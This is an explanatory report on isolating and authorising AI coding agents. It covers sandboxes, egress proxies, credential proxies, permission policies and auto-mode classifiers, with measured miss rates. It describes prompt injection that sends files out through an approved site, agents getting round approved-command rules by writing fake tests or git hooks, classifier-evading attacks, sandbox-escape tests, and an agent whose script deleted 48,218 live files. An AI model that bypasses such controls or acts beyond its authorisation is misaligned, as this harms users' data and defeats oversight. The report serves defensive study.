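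Nadella runs Microsoft, which sells AI products and security software to businesses and would profit if they followed this advice. The details therefore deserve close scrutiny, but the central recommendation agrees with what Anthropic learned from its own failures. The controls on a model's access must be outside the model, where it can't bypass or alter them. A second model can help as a supervisor, but relying on it alone produces what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", in which one system that nobody fully understands watches another.

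The comparison with employees has limits. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution deters most people from stealing, but a model faces neither. Employees also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. But millions of people may run copies of the same model, and an attack that works on one copy has a fair chance of working on the rest.

Nadella's essay lists seven principles, including independent audits and prompt disclosure of incidents. In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) singles out the emergency brake, which would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. The brake helps only if someone notices the danger in time. Sending a credentials file to a stranger takes a single command, and a person who has left an agent to sort invoices is probably not watching. Nadella's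 containment principle assumes from the start that the model is already compromised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter the company built after its own incidents, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. The company also checked its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but models had used configuration mistakes in several sandboxes.

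## How can an agent be isolated from the rest of a computer?

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, regardless of what its model outputs. Suppose the invoice-tidying agent follows a hidden instruction and tries to open the user's tax return in another folder. The software between the agent and the disk determines whether it succeeds, and that software varies a great deal. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) criticizes the practice of calling both containers and virtual machines "isolated", since they have different boundaries and fail in different ways.

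### What happens when an agent opens a file

Programs read files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by sending it a request known as a system call. Normally the kernel finds the file, checks whether the user's account may read it, and returns a handle the program can use to read the contents. An agent that inherits the user's rights passes this check and can read the tax return.

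Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, adds another check. Before running the agent's command, the harness gives the kernel a list of rules. When the command tries to open a file, such as a tax return, the kernel finds the file's real location and checks it against the rules. If they don't allow access, the attempt fails with the error "Operation not permitted". The same rules apply to every program the command starts, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script and running that instead.

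Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program give the kernel a list of permitted folders and give up access to everything else. When the program later tries to open a file, the kernel starts at the file and works upwards through the folders that contain it. If none is on the list, as with a tax return stored elsewhere, the kernel refuses access. The program can tighten these limits but never loosen them, and Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about a tool that uses Landlock, notes that they last as long as the process runs.

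Bubblewrap, also for Linux, can hide files altogether. It starts the command with its own view of the disk, which contains only the folders somebody chose to include. The command can see the invoices folder, perhaps as read-only, but if it tries to open the tax return, the kernel reports that no such file exists.

Linux sandboxes often add seccomp, which filters system calls by type. It can stop a program from opening network connections, but it can't restrict access to particular files because it can't read the memory that holds a file's name. Sandboxes therefore usually combine it with another mechanism. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how Codex on Linux used Landlock to control file access and seccomp to block network access.

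A container, such as one made with Docker, uses much the same kernel features as bubblewrap and adds a full set of system files and programs, so the agent appears to have a small computer to itself. If the user shares the invoices folder with the container, the agent's requests for invoices go to the real folder. The tax return isn't in the container's file system. But a container has no kernel of its own, so every request still goes to the kernel of the machine it runs on, and a flaw in that kernel could let the agent's code escape the container.

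gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. This is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. It intercepts the request for the tax return, looks among the files available to the sandbox, finds nothing and returns an error. The real kernel never receives the request. When the agent asks for an invoice, gVisor does fetch the contents from the real computer, but it uses a much smaller set of system calls than Linux normally offers. An attacker would usually have to defeat gVisor before attacking the real kernel. The security firm Pillar Security points out the catch, which is that gVisor's own correctness becomes critical.

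A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The agent's request goes to this kernel, which looks on a virtual disk, typically a large file on the real computer. The tax return isn't on that disk. If the user has shared the invoices folder, the guest kernel passes requests for invoices to a program on the real computer, which reads them from the folder. To reach anything else, the agent's code would have to break out through that program or through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

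Anthropic's documentation rates the isolation strength of its own sandbox software, which uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, as "good", and that of gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" when correctly set up. For Docker containers, it says only that the strength depends on the setup. The setup matters for all of these options, because an agent inside any of them can still see the files that the user has shared with it.

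### Reading, writing and deleting

An agent can have partial access to a folder. Anthropic offers three modes for folders in Claude Cowork: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. An agent that adds up invoices needs only read-only access. One that renames them needs to make changes in the folder but doesn't need to delete anything.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits file access by location. According to Anthropic's guide, commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain blocked folders. They can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, according to a later version of the guide. These defaults suit programming, where a command may need software installed anywhere on the disk, but they also let a command read the user's tax return unless the user adds a rule against it.

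Links complicate any rule about locations. A link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file or folder somewhere else. If the invoices folder contains a link called "old" that leads to the tax folder, a check that looks only at the text "Invoices/old/return.pdf" would classify a tax file as an invoice. Anthropic advises following the link before checking the location. On a Mac, the folder /tmp is also a link, and it leads to /private/tmp. Seatbelt checks the real location, so Anthropic's documentation tells users to name /private/tmp in their rules.

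### Egress control

File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read a password file and connect to any website can send the passwords away. If an agent has no network access but can change any file on the disk, it might alter the system to gain that access.

Claude Code's sandbox sends commands' network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on their behalf. When a command tries to download a software component, the proxy connects to the site if its domain is on the approved list. If the domain is new, the user is asked whether to allow the connection. The command cannot bypass the proxy because the operating system blocks other routes out.

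By default, this proxy checks which site a command names but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic's guidance on secure deployment warns that software in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination, and recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic when the stakes justify it. That proxy must be trustworthy, since it can read everything that passes through it.

Tidying invoices doesn't require any downloads. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it can connect to the model's provider from there, and the commands inside the sandbox can run without an internet connection.

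### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs to use a password or access key without having direct access to it. According to VentureBeat, the agent in most business deployments holds its own access tokens, so an attacker who compromises the agent also gets the tokens.

An operator can keep the real key outside the sandbox instead of giving it to the agent. The agent sends its request with no key, or with a placeholder that is useless elsewhere. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, adds the real key and forwards it. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for high-security deployments, and *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Docker's product.

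The proxy can also check what the agent is doing with the key. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the program that uploads code to GitHub has only a limited credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a proxy verifies this credential, checks the upload (for example, that it goes only to the permitted branch) and then attaches the real GitHub token. If an agent tries to overwrite a different branch, the proxy should block it, even though the real token would have allowed it.

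Keys can still get in by other routes. Programs inherit named values, called environment variables, from whatever started them, and developers often keep keys there. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* documents one open-source project's arrangements, which begin with clearing these variables before the agent starts. According to the document, the agent's file-reading tool will still put a secret in the prompt if the secret is in a project file.

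Keeping a key outside the sandbox protects it from theft, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it. As long as the proxy keeps adding the key to the agent's requests, the agent can do anything the key and the proxy's checks allow. The key should therefore have few permissions and expire soon. For each session, Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

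### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses different isolation in three products, mainly because they have different users and need different files.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Isolation | gVisor container | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Virtualization from Apple or Microsoft |
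| Reach into the user's disk | None | Reads almost anywhere, writes mainly in the working folder | The folder the user selects |
| Must the user judge commands? | No | Yes, when a command needs an exception | No |

The claude.ai design is the safest for the files on a user's computer because the agent can't reach them, but this also means it can't do tasks such as tidying a folder on a laptop. Each session gets a temporary file system, and the isolation mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers separate from one another.

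Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like Codex's, restricts only shell commands. The file tools, MCP tools and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run directly on the computer. Anthropic therefore says in its documentation that the built-in sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work. Such work needs the whole of Claude Code to run inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to an entire program.

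Another weakness is that a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. A persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user clicking "allow", can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. In Cowork's original design, the harness ran inside the virtual machine with everything else, and no component could exempt a command from isolation. Anthropic chose this design because an office worker shouldn't have to judge whether a line of shell code is safe.

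Anthropic later moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine, because Cowork did not work at all whenever the machine failed to start. Commands still run inside, and the company considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved locally installed MCP tools outside, where they run like any other software the user has installed. This weakens the isolation, since such a tool can have the inherited rights that the virtual machine was meant to remove.

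Prime Radiant, a company that makes tools for coding agents, has published prototypes with a similar division. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a setup in which the agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs on the computer as usual, but every command runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and sites the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for running code inside a restricted environment, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses a virtual machine.

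### Nvidia's layers

The chipmaker Nvidia has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets out the team's requirements for any coding agent. The agent must be blocked from connecting to arbitrary sites, writing outside the working folder, and writing to configuration files, wherever they are.

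The rule on configuration files matters because an agent's settings file may list commands to run at startup, and those often run outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed agent can edit that file, the commands it adds may later run with the user's full rights. Nvidia wants only the user to be able to change such files, by hand, with no "allow" button for the agent to trigger.

For everything else, Nvidia proposes four levels of file access:

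1. A company-wide list of forbidden files that no user can override.
2. Free reading and writing in the working folder, apart from configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions the task needs, such as reading one particular access key.
4. A refusal for anything else, unless the user approves that particular action.

Nvidia insists that the operating system enforce the limits. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but it can't control what a script does once the command starts it. Operating-system tools such as Seatbelt restrict the script as well.

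The scheme recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the working folder, using virtualization, and keeping keys outside the sandbox. The reasoning is apparently that a stolen file does little harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. This relies heavily on egress control, and the attack on Cowork, in which files left through an approved site, suggests that it relies on it too much. Preventing the agent from reading a sensitive file, such as a tax return, is safer than letting the agent read it and trying to block it from sending the contents out.

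Nvidia also recommends replacing sandboxes regularly, either after each task or, for virtual machines, perhaps weekly. Old sandboxes accumulate downloaded software, saved keys and files from earlier projects, all of which would be exposed to an attacker who got in. For the invoice agent, a new sandbox each month would keep March's documents out of reach of anything malicious that arrives in April.

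### Choosing between tools

People can isolate an agent with a separate tool instead of the sandbox that comes with it. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), from the security firm Kudelski, compares four such tools.

| Tool | Boundary | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| nono | Landlock or Seatbelt | Can be restricted with careful configuration | A "phantom key" with limited authority for each tool |
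| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM with its own kernel | Follows a network policy | A proxy outside the microVM adds them |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM with its own kernel | Public internet, with a policy for each task | A placeholder stands in for the real key |
| OpenShell | Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls | Denied unless the policy allows it | Detects them during setup |

Most of these details come from the tools' makers or supporters, including Sekaran and Selajev. They appear in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, the microsandbox website and NVIDIA's promotional pages for OpenShell. One of those pages, *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), concludes that NVIDIA's own tool is the best.

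The main choice is whether the agent shares the computer's kernel or has a separate one. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use a separate kernel, which gives stronger protection against hostile code designed to attack the kernel. OpenShell and nono, which share the kernel, can also keep an agent out of the wrong folder. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenShell fixes its file rules when the user creates the sandbox but allows changes to network rules while it runs. This seems sensible, because an agent halfway through a job is more likely to need a new website than a new part of the disk.

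These approaches can also work together. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, argues that no single technology covers every threat and recommends running OpenShell with Red Hat's sandboxed containers. Red Hat sells the containers, but the argument is sound because an outer virtual machine protects the kernel, and rules inside it can protect individual files.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a more direct test from September 2026. The firm set up a fake project with a file of access keys, put fake secrets elsewhere on the disk and told Claude models to escape. It tried six kinds of attack on four sandboxes, with approval prompts switched off so that only the sandbox could stop the models. None of the sandboxes stopped every attack.

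Claude Code's built-in sandbox blocked harmful writes well, but the agent read the key file and sent it to an outside site. Anthropic describes network access as denied by default, so the switched-off prompts or the configuration may have played a part, though TNG doesn't explain the result. On Linux, nono couldn't protect the key file because it was inside a permitted folder, and Landlock can't exclude a single file from a folder it has granted access to.

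The other two sandboxes were TNG's own and did better, so the comparison calls for some caution. One was a container that replaced the key file with an empty one. The agent had full administrator rights inside it and used them to wipe the container's entire file system, but the real computer was unharmed. TNG concludes that any of the four sandboxes is better than none.

### The 48,000 deleted files

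In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. No attacker was involved. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a Russian news report whose title begins "I broke something". The story comes from one developer, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the post.

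Claude Code was working on a project that analysed historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it had completed most of its tasks when it had to refresh a mirror, a second version of the project for testing. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

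The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere, in this case the live project. A junction can be deleted safely by removing the link without touching its destination. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the links in place, followed them and deleted the files in the destination folders. The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live.

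The deletions also damaged the project's Git folder, which held the history of earlier versions, and the developer had no current copy on another machine. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

If the agent had been allowed to write only to the mirror, an operating-system sandbox that checks files' real locations would have blocked the script from deleting the live files, whatever path it used to reach them. But coding agents usually have the project as their working folder, and Claude Code's default rules allow writing there. If the live files were in that folder, the default sandbox would have let the script delete them. To prevent that, the developer would have needed separate sandbox rules for this task that made the live project read-only.

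On Windows, the built-in sandbox and nono both need WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows. A Windows user who wanted isolation without WSL2 would have had to set up a container or a virtual machine.

Resolving links before checking paths would have helped only in combination with such a boundary. Following the junction would have shown that the files were in the live project, but blocking their deletion would still have required a rule protecting that project. The harness could not have caught the problem by examining the command before running it, because the command only called a cleanup script and did not mention the live files. Only the operating system, or better code in the script, could have checked each deletion.

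A no-delete mode covering the whole project would have saved the files even if nobody knew about the junctions. It would also have stopped the agent from deleting the old mirror, which was a legitimate part of the job, but the agent could have built a new mirror next to the old one and left the user to remove the old one. A no-delete mode doesn't by itself stop an agent from overwriting a file with nothing, which also loses the contents.

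A separate backup wouldn't have stopped the script, but it is the only one of the four measures that works whatever goes wrong. It has to be somewhere the agent can't write. Neither the Git history nor the mirror qualified, because the history was in the same place as the files and the mirror in 614 places held only a link to the original data. If the developer could have had just one of the four measures, a recent backup on another machine would have been the best choice, because they would have lost only the work done since the last copy.

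### What stays exposed

Isolation does not protect whatever the user gives the agent access to. A coding agent, for example, can still put harmful code in the project it is working on. The sandbox may limit the damage while the agent tests that code, but the developer will probably run it later outside the sandbox, with all of the developer's own permissions. Isolation also does not prevent the model's provider from receiving the files that Claude reads.

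An attacker can also use the channels that isolation leaves open. In the attack on Cowork, the egress control worked as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on the approved list. The proxy checked where the request was going but not whose account would receive the files, so it let the request through.

Anthropic now treats each entry on the list of approved sites as permission to do anything the site allows. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. Approving a code-sharing site so that an agent can download a component may also let the agent publish the user's files there. Anthropic fixed the problem for its own service by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to the service only if they carry the token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check had to be inside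 the virtual machine because requests from Cowork are indistinguishable from other customers' requests when they reach Anthropic's servers. Users usually can't add such a check for a website someone else runs.

Finally, the user has to trust the sandbox. Every kind of isolation depends on software such as a kernel, a hypervisor or a proxy, and sandboxes have had exploitable flaws. The weak point in Cowork was the proxy, which Anthropic had built itself. But two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

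Users have trouble judging how well a sandbox isolates an agent. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them, but praises Anthropic for publishing the details of its own. Anthropic has also released its sandbox runtime's code, so specialists can inspect it.

A sandbox can work correctly and still apply the wrong rules. If a user's settings file is missing, Anthropic's runtime starts anyway with strict defaults, so the company warns that a clean start doesn't prove the user's own settings have loaded. The same settings can also protect fewer files on Linux than on a Mac. The runtime blocks changes to certain sensitive files, but on Linux it lists those files at launch and misses any the agent creates later. On a Mac it checks each time a file is written, so it covers the new files too. When an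 unattended session ends on Linux, Anthropic advises reviewing whatever the agent created.

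## How can each action of an agent be authorised?

Isolation limits which files and sites an agent can reach. Within those limits, a policy decision point (NIST's term) must still decide whether the agent may take a particular action, such as deleting an invoice it has permission to read. For agents, the decision is usually "allow", "deny" or "ask the user".

### Five requests from an invoice agent

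For the task "tidy my invoices folder", a policy could consist of three rules:

1. The agent may read any file in the invoices folder.
2. It may rename files and move them within the folder, as long as no other file already has the new name.
3. It may do nothing else.

Suppose the agent makes five requests. It asks to read "scan_0043", which the first rule allows, and then to rename it "2026-03 electricity", which the second rule allows. The condition about existing names matters because renaming a file can overwrite, and so delete, another file with the same name. Next, the agent asks to delete an apparent duplicate. The policy blocks this because, although tidying might include deleting duplicates, the user didn't mention it and a mistake could be permanent. The policy also blocks the last two requests, which are to read the user's private key for logging in to a server, and to upload a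 file to a website.

Other tasks call for different answers.

| Request | Tidy my invoices | Add up my invoices | Remove duplicate invoices | Send March's invoices to my accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow for March |
| Rename it | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Delete it | Deny | Deny | Ask | Deny |
| Read a private key | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
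| Upload a file | Deny | Deny | Deny | Ask, for March's invoices and the accountant's address only |

The answer for the private key stays the same, even when a task involves logging in to a server. The agent doesn't need to hold the key, because a proxy outside the sandbox can use it on the agent's behalf.

A single policy for all four tasks would have to permit reading, renaming, deleting and sending at all times. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then make the agent do any of these when its task was only to add up totals. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) calls this gap between an agent's task and its permissions "context-privilege mismatch" and gives the example of an agent that summarises documents but can also make network requests.

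There are four main ways to decide on requests, and products often combine them.

| Method | What determines the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A list of permitted and forbidden actions | The list stays the same when the task changes |
| Task-based permissions | A prediction of what the task needs | A wrong prediction blocks the work or leaves excess access |
| Separate identity | Which agent is asking, and whether its credentials are still valid | A genuine agent can follow the wrong instructions |
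| Second model | A model's judgement of each action | The model makes mistakes |

### Fixed rules

A system with fixed rules needs an order of precedence, because several rules may apply to one request. *Metis* (2026) describes a permission system for software agents that uses such an order. The system first checks whether the agent is in planning mode, in which it may not change anything. It then checks for protected locations and secrets, then for a matching rule, and then whether the file is outside the permitted folders. If none of these checks decides the request, the session's default applies. Because the system checks for secrets before it looks for a matching rule, a user's rule allowing the agent to read everything would not expose a private key.

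Such checks are fast and predictable. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured a median round-trip delay of about 53 microseconds per action for one gate. Rules can also cover the values an agent passes to a tool. The Progent system, described in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), checks these values as well as the tool's name, so a rule could allow the "move" tool only when the destination is in the invoices folder.

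A gate that applies fixed rules decides about an agent's action and, according to *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026), "nothing about the *intent*" behind it. The gate also has to identify the action correctly. As a precaution, the gate in that study sent every action without an identifiable file to review. Relaxing this rule revealed that it had also been catching commands that would affect a file the gate had failed to find. One of these commands was then permitted instead of sent to review.

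### Why approving a command by name is weak

Many coding agents let users approve commands by name so that the agent can, for example, run tests without asking each time. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, shows how little this may restrict the agent. Suppose an agent may edit files in a project and run "go test", which runs a Go program's tests. Because a test is itself a program, an agent that decides the disk is too full can write a "test" that deletes the user's home folder and run it with the approved command, even though the rule would have blocked a direct command to delete the folder.

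The version-control program Git offers a similar route. Git can run a script, called a hook, whenever someone saves changes with "git commit". An agent allowed to edit files and run that command can write the hook and then trigger it. Alderson expects such workarounds to become more common as models improve, because the models try to finish the job.

Approving a programming language is broader still. If a user allows any command that starts with "python" so that the agent can read dates from invoices, the agent can run any Python program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had such rules, and another 5% allowed every shell command.

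A rule about names therefore needs a sandbox behind it, which would stop the false test from deleting the home folder.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Users also write rules in plain language. For example, a developer might write "never delete an invoice" in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads. This sentence becomes part of the prompt, and the model decides how to act on it. By contrast, the harness applies a deny rule in the settings before the action runs.

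In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. The August 2026 study used sentences from 481 public CLAUDE.md files that contained words such as "must", "never" and "do not". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules and matched them against the documented controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 sentences.

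Only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching built-in control when the control had to cover the whole rule. Looser standards raised the figure to about 16%. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because these controls can't inspect what a file contains. Rules with conditions often have no match either. For example, a developer may want the agent to publish software only when releasing a new version, but a permission rule can't check whether this is a release.

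Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because the developer never learns which rules are backed by a control. A rule's wording doesn't show this either, since rules with "never" and rules with "do not" had similar match rates.

Yan counted available controls and did not measure how often agents disobeyed, so these figures don't show that 95% of written rules have no effect. The count also left out custom scripts that could enforce more of the rules, and the search missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Written rules can affect an agent's behaviour considerably. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

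Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested agents' behaviour using a one-page rules file and a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. When Dhuri replaced the rules with a neutral file and removed the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. An error in the test script kept the gate on whenever the rules file was used with the service, so the study can't show how well the file works alone.

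The file also lowered Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. One of the file's rules called for a safeguard against duplicate requests, and Codex added it to programs whose tasks didn't ask for it. The other three agents had the same file but followed the task, and their scores changed little.

### Permissions that follow the task

Fixed rules would suit the invoice agent better if somebody rewrote them for each task. Companies have usually granted employees access by role, so that everyone in finance can open the same systems, because changing each person's access several times a day takes too much work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

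The September 2026 study tested a system with three layers. The first gives each department a maximum set of permissions. The second is a small language model that reads the task and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, except in departments whose work requires both.

Noyan used 600 office tasks invented for a fictional company with six departments. There were 15 possible permissions, and the riskiest counted three times as much as the safest. The small model was trained on 500 tasks and tested on the other 100. Compared with granting every permission for every task, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access. Adding the small model raised this to 84.4%.

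That result looks better than it is because the measure also counts the removal of access the agent needs, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In the test, the task model left 21% of tasks without at least one necessary permission, and the combined system left 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should keep this share below 10% while maintaining a set level of precision, and no version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, denied necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones more often.

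The layer that forbids certain combinations of permissions added nothing to the main result, because the task model never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the task model, this layer reduced three departments' access by 11.5–13.6%, but it also blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. Many of these tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the system removed it because the department also had the other.

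Noyan suggests refusing one permission in the pair once an agent has used the other. For example, an invoice agent could lose its web access after opening an invoice. The study did not test this.

Deciding permissions before the agent starts helps protect against prompt injection. The task model has read only the user's request at that point, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot influence the permissions it grants. But if an attacker persuades the user to paste in a malicious request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the model may grant whatever permissions the request needs. Noyan tested only legitimate tasks, so the study does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

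Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem of predicting which permissions a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites research in which leading models omitted permissions a task needed and also granted sensitive ones it didn't need. Making such a model more cautious would reduce the number of unneeded permissions it grants but cause it to omit more of the needed ones.

The service that receives a request can also check it against the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use a person's account with another, gives agents too much authority. Its proposed replacement, PAUTH, has each server check whether the values in a request follow from the user's task. For a task such as paying the March electricity bill, the bank would check that the payee and amount came from that bill. In tests with mock services, PAUTH accepted every legitimate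 task and rejected every malicious request. To use it, real banks and websites would have to add these checks to their own systems.

### A separate identity for the agent

The system has to treat the agent and its user as separate subjects for any of these rules to apply to the agent alone. The logs can then record which actions the agent took, and an administrator can block the agent without locking out the user.

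*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that does this for companies. When a user gives an agent a task, the platform starts a new copy of the agent and issues it a digital certificate that proves its identity. Every internal service can then identify the calling agent, which can reach only the services listed in its policy. The platform gives passwords and keys to the separate containers that run the agent's tools, never to the model's container. By default, it stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. The paper compares Agyn's features with those of rival platforms but reports no tests against attackers.

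Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but uploading a folder of invoices may take only seconds, so the credentials also need narrow permissions.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also proposes limiting how long an agent lasts. A permanent assistant holds the user's personal information and creates a temporary agent for each task. A filter gives the temporary agent only the information the task needs, and checks each later request for more. When the task ends, the temporary agent disappears, along with any malicious instructions it has picked up.

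Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity across services or act as an extension of the user, and suggests the answer may be a mix of both.

### Approval by a second model

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf.

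Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach this model, called the classifier. File reads and searches go ahead automatically, and so do edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually reverse through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. Deny rules apply before the classifier runs, and auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as those for any Python command, so that actions can't use them to bypass the classifier.

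The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it reads. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier and keeps out most injected text. If a malicious file contains an instruction to send a password to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can detect from the tool call and the user's messages that the user never asked for this.

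It works in two stages. The first quickly flags anything doubtful, which catches most dangerous actions but on its own would also block 8.5% of harmless ones. The second checks the flagged actions more carefully. Together, the stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but the second stage let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The full system caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised while trying to help.

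The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For instance, it might treat "tidy my invoices" as permission to delete invoices that look like duplicates.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe changes, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Even among the unsafe actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3%, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it checked.

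Much of the gap came from file edits. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. Ji and colleagues say their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Their test environment also kept its operational records in the project folder, which made the gap matter more. But an invoices folder is similar in that it probably has no version control, so if the agent overwrites a spreadsheet of payments, the user may have no earlier version to restore.

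Anthropic later strengthened auto mode and published new tests in August 2026. In one, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. In another, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to evade the classifier, and improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
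| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 142 unsafe changes in ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |

The miss rate seems to depend heavily on how clearly an action conflicts with the request. Sending a password to a stranger is easier to recognise as wrong than cancelling the job next to the intended one.

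Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, since only 0.09% succeeded without it. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a different attack, published later that month, that worked in 60–80% of a small number of runs.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283, and a downloaded project can't switch it on through its own settings. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, and describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

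### Anthropic's zero-trust guide

In May 2026, Anthropic published a guide for organisations that run agents. The announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), calls for identities backed by cryptography and permissions limited to each task. It lists three tiers of protection as Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but readers of the guide report them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced.

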